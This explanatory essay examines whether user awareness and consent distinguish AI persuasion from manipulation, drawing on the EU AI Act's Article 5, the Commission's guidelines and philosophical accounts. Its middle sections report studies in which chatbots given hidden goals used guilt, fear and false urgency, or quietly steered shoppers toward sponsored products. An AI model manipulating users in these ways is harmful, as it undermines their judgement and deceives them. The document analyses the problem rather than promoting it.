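# User Awareness and Free Consent in Telling AI Persuasion from Manipulation

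## Persuasion, manipulation and the test of awareness and consent

Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of changing what a person believes, wants or does. Persuasion is open and leaves the person able to judge it and reject it, while manipulation bypasses or distorts the person's judgement. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to distinguish the two. Regulators now need an answer too, because chatbots, tutoring apps and shopping assistants influence people on a large scale and the European Union has banned some of the ways they might do it. One test is whether the person knows about the influence and can freely accept or refuse it.

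Suppose a language-learning app has two versions. Both use identical flashes of the Spanish word *pan* over a picture of a loaf of bread, too brief for the learner to notice, on the theory that the learner will absorb the word anyway. The silent version never discloses the flashes. The open version first explains the flashes and their purpose, asks whether the learner wants them, and gives an ordinary course to anyone who declines.

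The European Commission, the EU's executive body, discusses a case much like this one in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to the guidelines, a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster is not manipulative if it operates transparently and respects the user's free and informed choice to consent or not. The general test in the same passage is that people being persuaded know of the influence attempt and "can freely and autonomously choose it", while people being manipulated lack that free choice because they are unaware of the technique or its impact. By this standard, only the silent version is manipulative.

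A user can be unaware of an influence while being free to refuse it, or the reverse. Suppose the silent version had an off switch, buried in the settings under "display effects". The learner could refuse the flashes at any time, but she wouldn't know there was anything to refuse. Or suppose the open version explained everything, then locked the lessons she had already paid for unless she agreed. She would know what was going on but have no real choice. Freedom also depends on knowledge. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a person cannot consent to an influence she is unaware of, and may fail to resist it even if she would have wanted to. They call this problem covertness, the degree to which someone is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

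Even in the open version, a learner who knows about the method and agrees to it doesn't notice the individual cues flashed to her. Much of the difficulty with the test comes from this gap between knowing about the method and noticing each cue.

The Commission's example is based on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its Article 5 lists the practices it forbids outright. These include harmful manipulation, subject to several conditions, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets Article 5. The European Commission (2025) approved them as a draft on 4 February 2025 and left formal adoption until every language version was ready; the text in later circulation is dated 29 July 2025. The Guidelines do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice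 of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission describes its own examples as "merely indicative", so judges do not have to accept its conclusion about the language app.

### The basic terms

A phone shop is enough to illustrate the main terms. A salesman wants a customer to take the more expensive contract.

If he shows her the coverage map and the prices, tells her which contract he would like her to buy and lets her think it over, he is using *persuasion*. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, call this rational persuasion: the persuader's goals are transparent, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the person ends up authentically endorsing the new belief. Persuasion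 need not be cold. The Commission allows it to appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided the information is accurate and the person can still weigh it. (Usage varies here. Akbulut and colleagues also use plain "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. The Commission treats the two as opposites.)

If the salesman remarks that her children must be embarrassed by that old handset, he has moved to *manipulation*. The remark gives her no reason to think the contract is good value. It makes her feel ashamed and relies on that shame to sell the contract. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Other definitions emphasize what the target fails to notice. The *International AI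 Safety Report 2026* refers to influence without the person's "full awareness or understanding", and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, with the influencer's intentions obscured. But some apparent manipulation is open. In an example from Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), a child nags his parents for an ice cream. The parents know exactly what he is doing, and many people would still call it manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how to treat such cases.

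*Coercion* restricts a person's options by force or threat. The salesman keeps the customer's own phone until she signs. A coerced person is usually fully aware of the influence but not free to refuse it, so the test cannot rely on awareness alone.

*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief. The salesman deceives the customer if he tells her that her phone will stop working next month when he knows it won't. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a form of manipulation, while Article 5 lists deceptive techniques separately from manipulative ones.

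A *subliminal technique* is a stimulus or method that affects people without their consciously noticing it, such as a voice murmuring "upgrade today" beneath a shop's music, too faintly to make out. Popular ideas about such techniques owe a lot to stories about hidden messages telling cinema audiences to drink Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) says that popular and sometimes philosophical accounts wildly exaggerate the power of subliminal techniques. These techniques are still a useful test case, because a subliminal message that worked would be one of the clearest possible examples of influence without judgement. But "subliminal" describes only how a stimulus reaches someone, so whether the whole arrangement is manipulative is a separate question. The Commission's language app example depends on this distinction.

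Much ordinary influence does not fit any of these terms well. Influence can fall short of rational argument without being manipulative. For example, a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make a better impression than the suit rationally justifies, but hardly anyone would call that manipulative. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is using a nudge, a subtle and non-coercive push towards what the manager considers a better choice. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

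### What kind of influence, whether it is wrong, whether it is illegal

Arguments about AI manipulation tend to conflate three questions: what kind of influence is involved, whether it is morally wrong, and whether the law forbids it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates whether an influence is manipulative (the identification question) from whether it is wrong (the evaluation question). Its standard example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. This is plainly manipulation, yet most people would say he should do it. One common way to reconcile those judgements is to hold that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but a weightier reason can override it. On that view, the interrogator should still prefer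 an honest method if one would work. Others hold only that there is a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in some settings, such as football, where feinting does not wrong an opponent.

Conversely, persuasion can be wrong, as when a man uses honest arguments to talk his friend into a burglary.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "manipulation," which usually carries disapproval. Noggle notes that theorists disagree about whether a definition has to explain that disapproval or should identify a kind of influence and leave the moral judgment for later. The second approach is much easier to use with a test like awareness and consent, because anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence has to decide whether the app did wrong before they can say whether it manipulated the user.

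Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds and leaves her worse off. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, whether or not it works. The AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In its Guidelines, the Commission therefore places some practices outside the ban even though it describes them as manipulative. One example is security training that sends employees fake phishing messages. The training may exploit cognitive biases without the employees' awareness, and it distorts their behaviour for a while, but its purpose is to teach them and it does no serious damage.

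The European Commission stresses that a practice that Article 5 does not ban may still break data protection, consumer or discrimination law. If the open version of the app got the learner's informed consent to the flashes and then sold the record of her reaction times to an insurer, that consent would not cover the sale.

Awareness and consent bear most directly on whether an influence is persuasion or manipulation. The Commission's conclusion that the language app "is not manipulative" is a classification, although it appears in a passage about what falls outside a legal prohibition. It takes a separate argument to get from "she agreed to it" to "it wasn't manipulation", from there to "nobody did anything wrong", and from there to "it was legal".

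### Why AI makes the test harder to apply

If a broadcaster hid a subliminal message in a television advertisement, every viewer would receive the same message, and a regulator could examine the tape frame by frame. An AI system can write a different message for every user and rewrite it as the conversation goes on. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a loop in which the system tries to influence one person, detects how she reacts, adjusts its tactics and tries again until it reaches its objective. An outsider has no single message to examine, and what one user noticed or understood may reveal little about the next. Existing legal tests also fit poorly. The test in EU consumer law is how a sales practice is likely to affect the average consumer, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* observes that this perspective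 may not help when the system has tailored its message to one individual.

It is less certain how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasive power. Akbulut and colleagues report conflicting results from earlier experiments. One group found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. Even if the effects are small, tailoring remains a problem for the test because a message that only one person ever sees is hard to check.

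An AI system can also learn manipulative methods that nobody chose to give it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A language model may reproduce the manipulation that is common in the human writing it learns from. Or developers may train a system to increase some measure of human response, such as approval, clicks or viewing time, and manipulation turns out to increase it. Their example of the second is a video recommender that draws people into a very long series. Viewers keep watching because they have already watched for so many hours, a bias known as the sunk cost fallacy, and viewing time rises even though nobody at the company planned to exploit that bias.

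This is a problem for the open version of the language app. Its consent screen can fully disclose the flashes, because the designers put them there. But if the app has also learned that slightly guilt-inducing reminders bring people back for the next lesson, the designers may not know to disclose that. The learner would then have consented to the flashes but not to the use of guilt.

Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence of how often a model uses such methods unasked. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the conversations about public policy, the researchers gave the model a covert goal of winning the participant over to one side of an issue. They explicitly instructed one version to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version the same kind of goal without those instructions, and told it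 not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A second AI model searched the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version with explicit instructions and 8.8 per cent from the version without them.

The lower figure comes from a model that had still been given a hidden agenda, so it concerns methods the model used without being asked, but in pursuit of a goal it had been assigned. Appeals to fear were also among the most frequent cues, and not every appeal to fear is manipulative; a graphic warning about smoking may simply help people grasp a real danger. Counting cues is also a poor guide to whether a system has changed anyone's mind. On the policy topics, both versions of the model influenced people more than a set of static information cards did, but there was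 no significant difference between the two versions, even though one used manipulative cues more than three times as often.

Companies that run chatbots steer them with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that takes precedence over what the user asks. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most providers keep these prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as making safety rules harder to get around, but the secrecy also hides commercial aims. In experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots with hidden instructions to promote sponsored products steered shoppers towards those products, mostly without the shoppers noticing.

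Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users. About 43 per cent knew that system prompts existed, 45 per cent had suspected they did and 12 per cent had no idea. The respondents were fairly experienced, with 44 per cent using AI at least once a day, so awareness may well be lower among the general public. Users can also know that system prompts exist without knowing what they contain. About 89 per cent wanted at least some transparency, but only 27 per cent wanted to see the full text, and others preferred a summary.

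Publishing the prompt would not settle the question of consent for long. Some companies publish theirs, but *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that providers can change them at short notice and often do so as a quick fix. In July 2025, xAI changed the published instructions of its Grok chatbot several times within a single week, adding and removing lines about political correctness and about whose opinions the answers should reflect. A user who read and accepted the instructions on the Wednesday would have been using a chatbot with different instructions by the weekend.

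## Where awareness and consent enter the EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans manipulation only when several conditions are met, and a lack of consent is not one of them. A chatbot whose hidden instructions change from day to day may be manipulating its users, but that alone does not make it illegal in the EU. The word "consent" does not appear in the provision, while awareness comes in indirectly, through the phrases "beyond a person's consciousness" and "informed decision". The idea that free consent can make a subliminal technique acceptable comes from the Commission's Guidelines, which courts do not have to follow.

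### The conditions of the ban

According to the European Commission, the ban applies only when four causally linked conditions are all met. Someone must place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

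The condition about marketing and use applies to the company that supplies the system (the provider) and to any organisation that uses it under its own authority (the deployer). It has little to do with what the user knows. A learner who practises Spanish at home is neither a provider nor a deployer, so switching on the flashes does not make her responsible for them under the Act.

Consent does appear in the rules on research, which set the limits of this condition. The Act exempts scientific research, and the Commission gives studies of how people respond to AI-driven subliminal stimuli as an example. Testing a system in real-world conditions falls under a separate regime, which requires free and informed consent from the participants. In the Commission's example, a town wants to test facial recognition in its streets during carnival and recruits volunteers for the cameras to identify. Their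 willingness does not exempt the town, which must either comply with the Act's ordinary requirements or test under the special regime. The legislators were therefore able to require consent when they wanted to, and even here they made it only one of several safeguards.

The condition about technique directly concerns awareness. The Act does not define subliminal techniques, except as techniques beyond a person's consciousness. The Commission adds that the person remains "unaware of such influence, how it works, or its effects" on her decisions or opinions. Besides words flashed on a screen, its examples include sounds masked by other sounds, touches too faint to notice, drawing a user's attention to one thing so that she misses another, and altering her sense of time so that she grows impatient.

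The Commission calls the language app's techniques subliminal even when the user has agreed to them, though it is not obvious that the open version still meets this description. The flashes are as invisible as before, which seems to be enough under the wording of Article 5, but the learner now knows that the app is influencing her and how, so she is no longer unaware in the Commission's sense. On the Commission's reading, if disclosure and consent keep the app outside the ban, they must do so through one of the other conditions.

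Awareness matters less for the other two kinds of technique. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed, or objectively aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or a moment of weakness. Many such techniques go unnoticed, but the Commission accepts that some do not. *Recital 29* in the Act's explanatory preamble, as the European Commission reproduces it, extends the concern to techniques that people know about but cannot resist. The word "purposefully" is misleading, because the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data without any human intending it.

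Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission thinks a chatbot that sometimes generates false information by accident may not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has properly explained its limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health and elections. Labelling chatbots and deepfakes also reduces the risk of deception but does not remove it.

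### What counts as an informed decision

Awareness matters most in the ban's condition that a technique materially distort behaviour. A technique does this if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The Commission reads "appreciably" as requiring a substantial reduction in her ability to decide for herself.

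Under paragraph 79 of the Guidelines (February 2025 numbering), a person making an informed decision has to know and understand her options, the risks and benefits of each, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". A customer choosing a phone contract would normally count as well informed if she knew the prices and the coverage, but under paragraph 79 she would also need to know how an AI sales assistant might be influencing her as she chose. The silent version of the language app clearly fails this standard, while the open version can meet it. Because the Guidelines refer to "possible" effects, the provider only has to explain what the flashes might do, which it can know, and not exactly what they will do to a particular learner.

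A harder problem is which decision has to be informed. This is easy to miss in the language app example, because absorbing the word *pan* is hardly a decision. Suppose instead that a share-trading app offers its customers subliminal cues to make them bolder. It explains the cues and their likely effects, and one customer agrees. Over the next month he buys risky shares and loses his savings. His decision to switch on the cues was informed, but when he bought the shares, cues he could not notice were pushing him towards a purchase he would not otherwise have made.

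Nothing impaired his ability to decide when he opted in, but something probably did when he made each trade. The wording of Article 5 favours judging the trades, because they are the decisions he would not otherwise have taken and the ones that caused the harm. Paragraph 79 supports his case less, since he knew while trading that the cues might be affecting him. Neither text settles which decision counts, and the answer matters a great deal for any tool that people agree to in advance.

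To decide whose understanding regulators should examine, the Commission follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group a technique targets. They need to prove only that the technique was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. The Commission also cites two Court of Justice rulings on the directive. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the court held that even accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it in a distorting way. In *Compass Banca* (2024), it accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

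If courts applied these rulings to the AI Act, a consent screen could be accurate in every sentence and still fail because it puts some facts in large type and leaves others for the fourth page. Showing that one unusually careful user had understood everything would not help the provider much. The Commission allows authorities to consider a specific individual instead of the average person when a system tailors its influence so closely that the average person is not a useful benchmark. This partly answers the worry that a test based on the average consumer does not work for personalised messages.

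The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because they are young, old, disabled or in a vulnerable social or economic position, and it does not mention an informed decision. The Commission says this is because these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions, so they cannot protect themselves as less vulnerable adults might. A toy company therefore could not rely on having told a seven-year-old how its toy keeps her playing.

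### Harm and its cause

The European Commission's account of significant harm does not include awareness or consent. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, its context, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and whether the damage lasts or can be undone. Bruises and temporary discomfort will not usually qualify, but serious injury will, as will a system that encourages self-harm.

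The ability to withdraw consent could still matter here, because the Commission treats short-lived and reversible effects as less significant unless they occur often, and a user who can switch a technique off at once may be able to stop the damage early. Consent helps much less when the harm falls on someone else. Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to "another person or group of persons". If the trader in the example loses money that belonged to his whole family, his agreement to the cues does not count as their consent.

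There must be a causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. According to the Commission, much depends on whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A provider is not responsible for outside events it could not foresee or control, such as a user's depression over something in her private life. The system's transparency can also affect the conclusion. The Commission encourages providers to explain how their systems work, disclose their limitations, give users suitable controls and follow industry standards.

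The Guidelines do not say that an informed opt-in breaks this causal chain. Their emphasis on foreseeability counts against a provider who argues that the user brought the result on himself, since a company that sells cues for making people bolder can foresee that some customers will be too bold.

### What the Commission means by lawful persuasion

After going through the conditions, the Commission uses paragraphs 127 to 131 of the February 2025 text to contrast manipulation with what it calls lawful persuasion. It draws the contrast in four ways and qualifies each one.

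The main difference between persuasion and manipulation is transparency. Manipulation uses covert techniques "in most cases" and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they were fully aware of the influences on them. A system that persuades explains what it is for and how it works, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate it. This is a stricter standard than we usually apply to each other, since an honest salesman need not explain how his sales pitch works.

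The Commission also asks whose interests the influence serves. It says manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This is a weak test, because a salesman can honestly talk someone into a contract that mostly benefits the salesman, and a doctor can trick a patient for the patient's own good. The Commission compares a company that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support with an advertiser that secretly reads their emotions to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The advertiser is both secretive and harmful to its customers, so the comparison cannot show whether the secrecy or the harm makes it manipulative.

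An AI practice is also "more likely" to be lawful persuasion if it meets the transparency and fairness standards in other laws, including data-protection rules on consent where they apply. Such compliance is sensible evidence but not proof. A new technique may comply with every other law only because legislators did not foresee it.

Finally, consent matters "in certain cases", which the Commission does not list. The language app example rests on the rule in paragraph 130 that, in manipulative interactions, "the lack of awareness of the techniques or their impact" negates free choice. Because of the "or", a learner who knew that the app flashed words at her, but not that they could affect her, would still lack free choice. Read strictly, the rule would condemn much ordinary advertising, because people who recognise an advertisement seldom know how it affects them. Paragraph 79 suggests a more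 workable reading, in which people need to know the system's possible effects but need not measure its actual ones.

Under the rule, awareness is necessary for free choice but does not guarantee it. For example, the learner who knows about the flashes does not choose freely if she has to accept them to reach lessons she has already paid for.

### How consent left the article

The Commission's 2021 proposal was narrower than the final law. It covered subliminal techniques used to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It did not include purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as separate categories, and it had no exception for people who consented.

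The European Parliament (2023) widened the ban and added an exception in the amendments it adopted in June 2023. The exception would have allowed subliminal techniques in AI systems intended for approved therapeutic purposes if the people exposed to them, or their legal guardians where necessary, had given specific informed consent. This was the closest the Act came to a consent rule in the provision itself, but it was narrow and would not have covered a language app.

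The negotiators then had to reconcile this with the Commission's proposal and the version the member states' governments had agreed in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three texts side by side during the talks. Article 5 of the final law no longer contained the exception.

The exception now appears only in the preamble. Recital 29 says that the bans on manipulation and exploitation should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as the psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation, when practitioners follow the applicable law and medical standards. It gives explicit consent as an example of those standards. This exception is in one respect broader than Parliament's version, because it covers manipulative techniques in general and not only subliminal ones. But consent plays a smaller part, since it no longer triggers the exception by itself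 and is only one of the things that lawful treatment may involve.

Even this consent differs from the awareness that the Guidelines describe. Recital 29 allows a legal representative to consent on a patient's behalf, so the patient may receive a treatment that works outside his awareness without ever having known about it. Medical law treats this as consent, and it can protect a patient who is unable to decide, but it does not mean that he was aware of the influence and chose it.

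The legislators considered a consent exception, confined it to therapy and then removed it from the article, which suggests that they did not want a general one. Or they may have thought an exception unnecessary, because someone who freely agrees to a technique she understands has made an informed decision, so the ban would not apply anyway. The drafts fit either explanation, but the wording favours caution, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create an exception to it, and this recital is about medicine.

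### How much the consent rule can carry

The wider rule, that consent can make a subliminal technique non-manipulative outside medicine, therefore rests on one paragraph of non-binding guidance. In practice, that paragraph may have more influence than its legal status suggests. The European Commission wants national authorities to use the Guidelines so that they treat similar cases alike, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, presents them on its Article 5 page, *Prohibited practices*. A provider that had followed the language app example closely would at least have a reasonable argument to put to an inspector.

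It would be less safe in front of a judge. The Commission says the prohibitions have direct effect, which means people affected by a banned practice can rely on them in national courts and ask for an interim injunction. Such a claimant could concede everything the consent screen says and still argue that Article 5 contains no consent defence.

The provider could reply that courts should interpret the ban narrowly. The Commission recommends this because a breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. But in discussing harm, the Commission also cites the Act's aim of ensuring "a high level of protection", which supports a broader reading.

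The consent rule is easiest to justify if consent counts as evidence rather than as a defence. The article bans a technique only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and well-informed, freely given agreement is good evidence that it does not. On this view, the Guidelines describe one way a practice can fail to meet the conditions of the ban rather than adding an exception to it.

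The language app does not test this, however, because it would probably escape the ban whether or not the learner consented. Learning vocabulary quickly seems unlikely to cause her significant harm. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk systems, found no recorded incidents involving AI systems for self-taught learning. Consent matters legally in cases like the trading app, where the technique is subliminal, the behaviour changes and someone suffers significant harm. The provider would then have to rely entirely on consent, and would be citing the language app, where consent made little difference to the outcome.

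### Vagueness and the harm threshold

Critics have complained about the ban's wording from the start. The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "purposefully manipulative techniques", "deceptive techniques" or "significant harm". The German technology news site heise online reported in *AI Act in practice*, its article on the new Guidelines, that undefined terms and open-ended wording were causing uncertainty among the companies that had to comply. Companies that misinterpret the ban risk large fines.

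One reply is that a precise list of forbidden techniques would soon be out of date and would show manipulators exactly what to avoid. Consumer law has long used phrases like "average consumer", which courts have interpreted case by case. The Guidelines have also made the kinds of technique much clearer. They have clarified "significant harm" less, since the Commission offers factors to weigh but no threshold. In its 2026 review, the Commission says it will monitor how member states interpret significant financial harm in cases of AI-assisted fraud, so it does not yet know what the threshold will be there.

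The harm requirement has also drawn criticism. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the original proposal seemed to permit manipulative systems as long as they were unlikely to harm an individual. They pointed out that harm can build up gradually, even if no single event is serious enough to cross a threshold.

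The final Act addresses part of this objection. Article 5(1)(a) now covers harm to groups, and it applies where a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it. Recital 29 adds damage to financial interests and harms that accumulate over time. Defenders of the threshold can also point to other EU laws. As the Commission notes, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and EU audiovisual law strictly prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications.

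But no adjustment of the threshold will satisfy someone who thinks manipulation is wrong even when it does no further damage. Akbulut and colleagues call this wrong "process harm", and Article 5(1)(a) does not cover it. A streaming service could secretly override its viewers' judgement about what to watch every evening for a year, and the ban would not apply unless significant harm was at least reasonably likely to follow. There is a decent case for keeping the heaviest fines in the Act for serious damage, but it means we can infer very little from a finding of "not prohibited" about whether people knew of an influence or could refuse it.

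### Enforcement

The prohibitions applied long before anyone had the job of enforcing them. In the Guidelines, the Commission expected supervision and fines to begin on 2 August 2025. In its review of 20 May 2026, it stated that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities. Until then, anyone harmed by a banned practice had to rely on the national courts.

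The review therefore has little evidence of how the prohibitions work in practice. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and they repeatedly said they had almost no concrete cases to judge it by. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development. About 30 per cent deserved closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those either fell under Article 5 or came close enough to be worth assessing. That share covers every practice in Article 5, including facial recognition, and the Commission gives no separate number for manipulation.

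Such a database would probably miss much of the manipulation that concerns Article 5(1)(a) in any case. It collects incidents mainly from media reports, and people who do not know that a system has influenced them cannot tell a journalist about it. The complaints procedure has the same weakness. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but the harder a technique is to notice, the fewer complaints people will make about it. Authorities will therefore have to look for covert techniques themselves.

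The Commission has promised to revise the Guidelines as experience accumulates. Its web page for them, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), showed no revised edition in June 2026, but the list of prohibitions has changed. The Commission's review considered AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It concluded that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover these systems, despite the lack of consent, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

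The legislators have since closed the gap with a separate ban. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, reports that the ban covers systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material where the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to stop. The Act's list of prohibitions now includes consent, but only the consent of the person depicted, whom the system is not trying to influence.

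## Why hidden influence is said to take away choice, and whether open influence can manipulate

According to the Commission's Guidelines, people who are unaware of a technique cannot freely choose it. Philosophers have debated versions of this idea for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one back to the political theorist Alan Ware, who in 1981 characterised manipulation as influence whose target does not know or understand how it affects her. The argument from concealment has three steps:

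1. To choose freely whether an influence affects her, a person must be able to weigh it or refuse it.
2. Nobody can weigh or refuse an influence she does not know about.
3. So a hidden influence takes away her free choice about it.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known recent defence of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

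One of their examples is an advertisement for a psychiatrist that the advertiser shows only to people it suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. A man who sees the advertisement can read every word, but he can't tell why it reached him at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems and think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call a system's influence persuasion if the user knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but does not agree. Under these definitions, open influence cannot be manipulation, which is the part of the view that critics attack most.

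### What concealment takes away

The first step seems too demanding, because we rarely consider what influences us. Few people in a café think about how the music affects how long they stay. Susser and colleagues therefore require only that a person be able, in principle, to reflect on her motives and endorse them. Café music usually meets this condition, since a customer who wondered about it could work out what it was for.

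The second step is slightly too strong. A shopper who never buys anything on the day she first sees it protects herself against sales tricks she has never heard of. But this rule will also make her miss some good offers, and she still can't respond to a particular trick unless she knows about it.

Hidden influence also takes away less choice than the conclusion suggests. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, argues that manipulation does not deprive people of choice, because a manipulator typically relies on the target to make one. The depressed man still decides whether to ring the psychiatrist. Concealment takes away his choice about the influence, because he cannot respond to the advertisement's timing by discounting the message or waiting until he feels better to decide.

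Susser and colleagues think this loss is a harm even when the result is good. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Similarly, someone who secretly steers a man towards better food and more exercise makes him healthier but less able to understand his own behaviour. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could justify this harm.

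### Hidden influence that is not manipulation

An influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the example of a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may never notice her help, but she has no wish to hide it and is not manipulating him.

Similarly, suppose the language app brings back old words just before the learner is likely to forget them, but never explains its timing. She doesn't know why *pan* has come up again, and the timing affects what she remembers. But the app is only giving her practice in words she came to learn, and it doesn't exploit any weakness in how she makes decisions.

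Neither case refutes Susser and colleagues, who say manipulation also requires an intention and the exploitation of a weakness. But the cases do show that a person's unawareness of an influence is not enough to show that it manipulated her. This mistake is easy to make with AI because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people understand these systems so poorly that much of what the systems do may already count as covert. Researchers also can't rely on asking users what they noticed, because users may be wrong about what a system did, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

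A better question is whether the influence works only because the person is unaware of it. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers such influence manipulative, but does not claim that all manipulation works this way. The nurse's help would work just as well if the patient were watching, whereas the psychiatrist's advertisement would probably be less effective with a note explaining its timing.

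The silent version of the language app is harder to classify. Hiding the flashes takes away the learner's chance to refuse them, but if they teach anything, they may teach her just as well when she knows about them. Asking Strudler's question therefore won't show that the silent version is manipulative, although the Commission would say it is.

### Open influence that seems manipulative

Critics of the hidden-influence view mostly object with cases in which nothing seems to be hidden. Klenk collects several, including one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Janice may know exactly what he is doing.

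In another example, from Moti Gorin, an employee competes for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he is open about wanting her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

Klenk adds a digital case of his own, in which Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans to have children. She knows exactly why the advertisements are appearing and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

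Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. That is plausible for a clumsy salesman, but Gorin's employee isn't trying to hide anything. According to Werner (2024) in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues also reply that open influence is either coercion or persuasion, even if it persuades with bad reasons.

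Janice's father hasn't coerced her, because he hasn't threatened her or closed off any of her options. But he is hardly just giving her a reason, since mentioning his worry once would have done that. He keeps mentioning it because the repetition wears her down.

Some influence falls between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose book on informed consent the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs the drug, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not close to impossible. They call this manipulation. Anyone who insists that manipulation must be hidden needs another term for this kind of open pressure.

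Intuitions about such cases differ, so Klenk also has a more general argument. A car salesman might play on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in this model. If manipulation has to be hidden, this counts as manipulation only if the buyer fails to notice, which depends on how alert he is, or even on luck. Klenk thinks this view also puts some of the blame on victims and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

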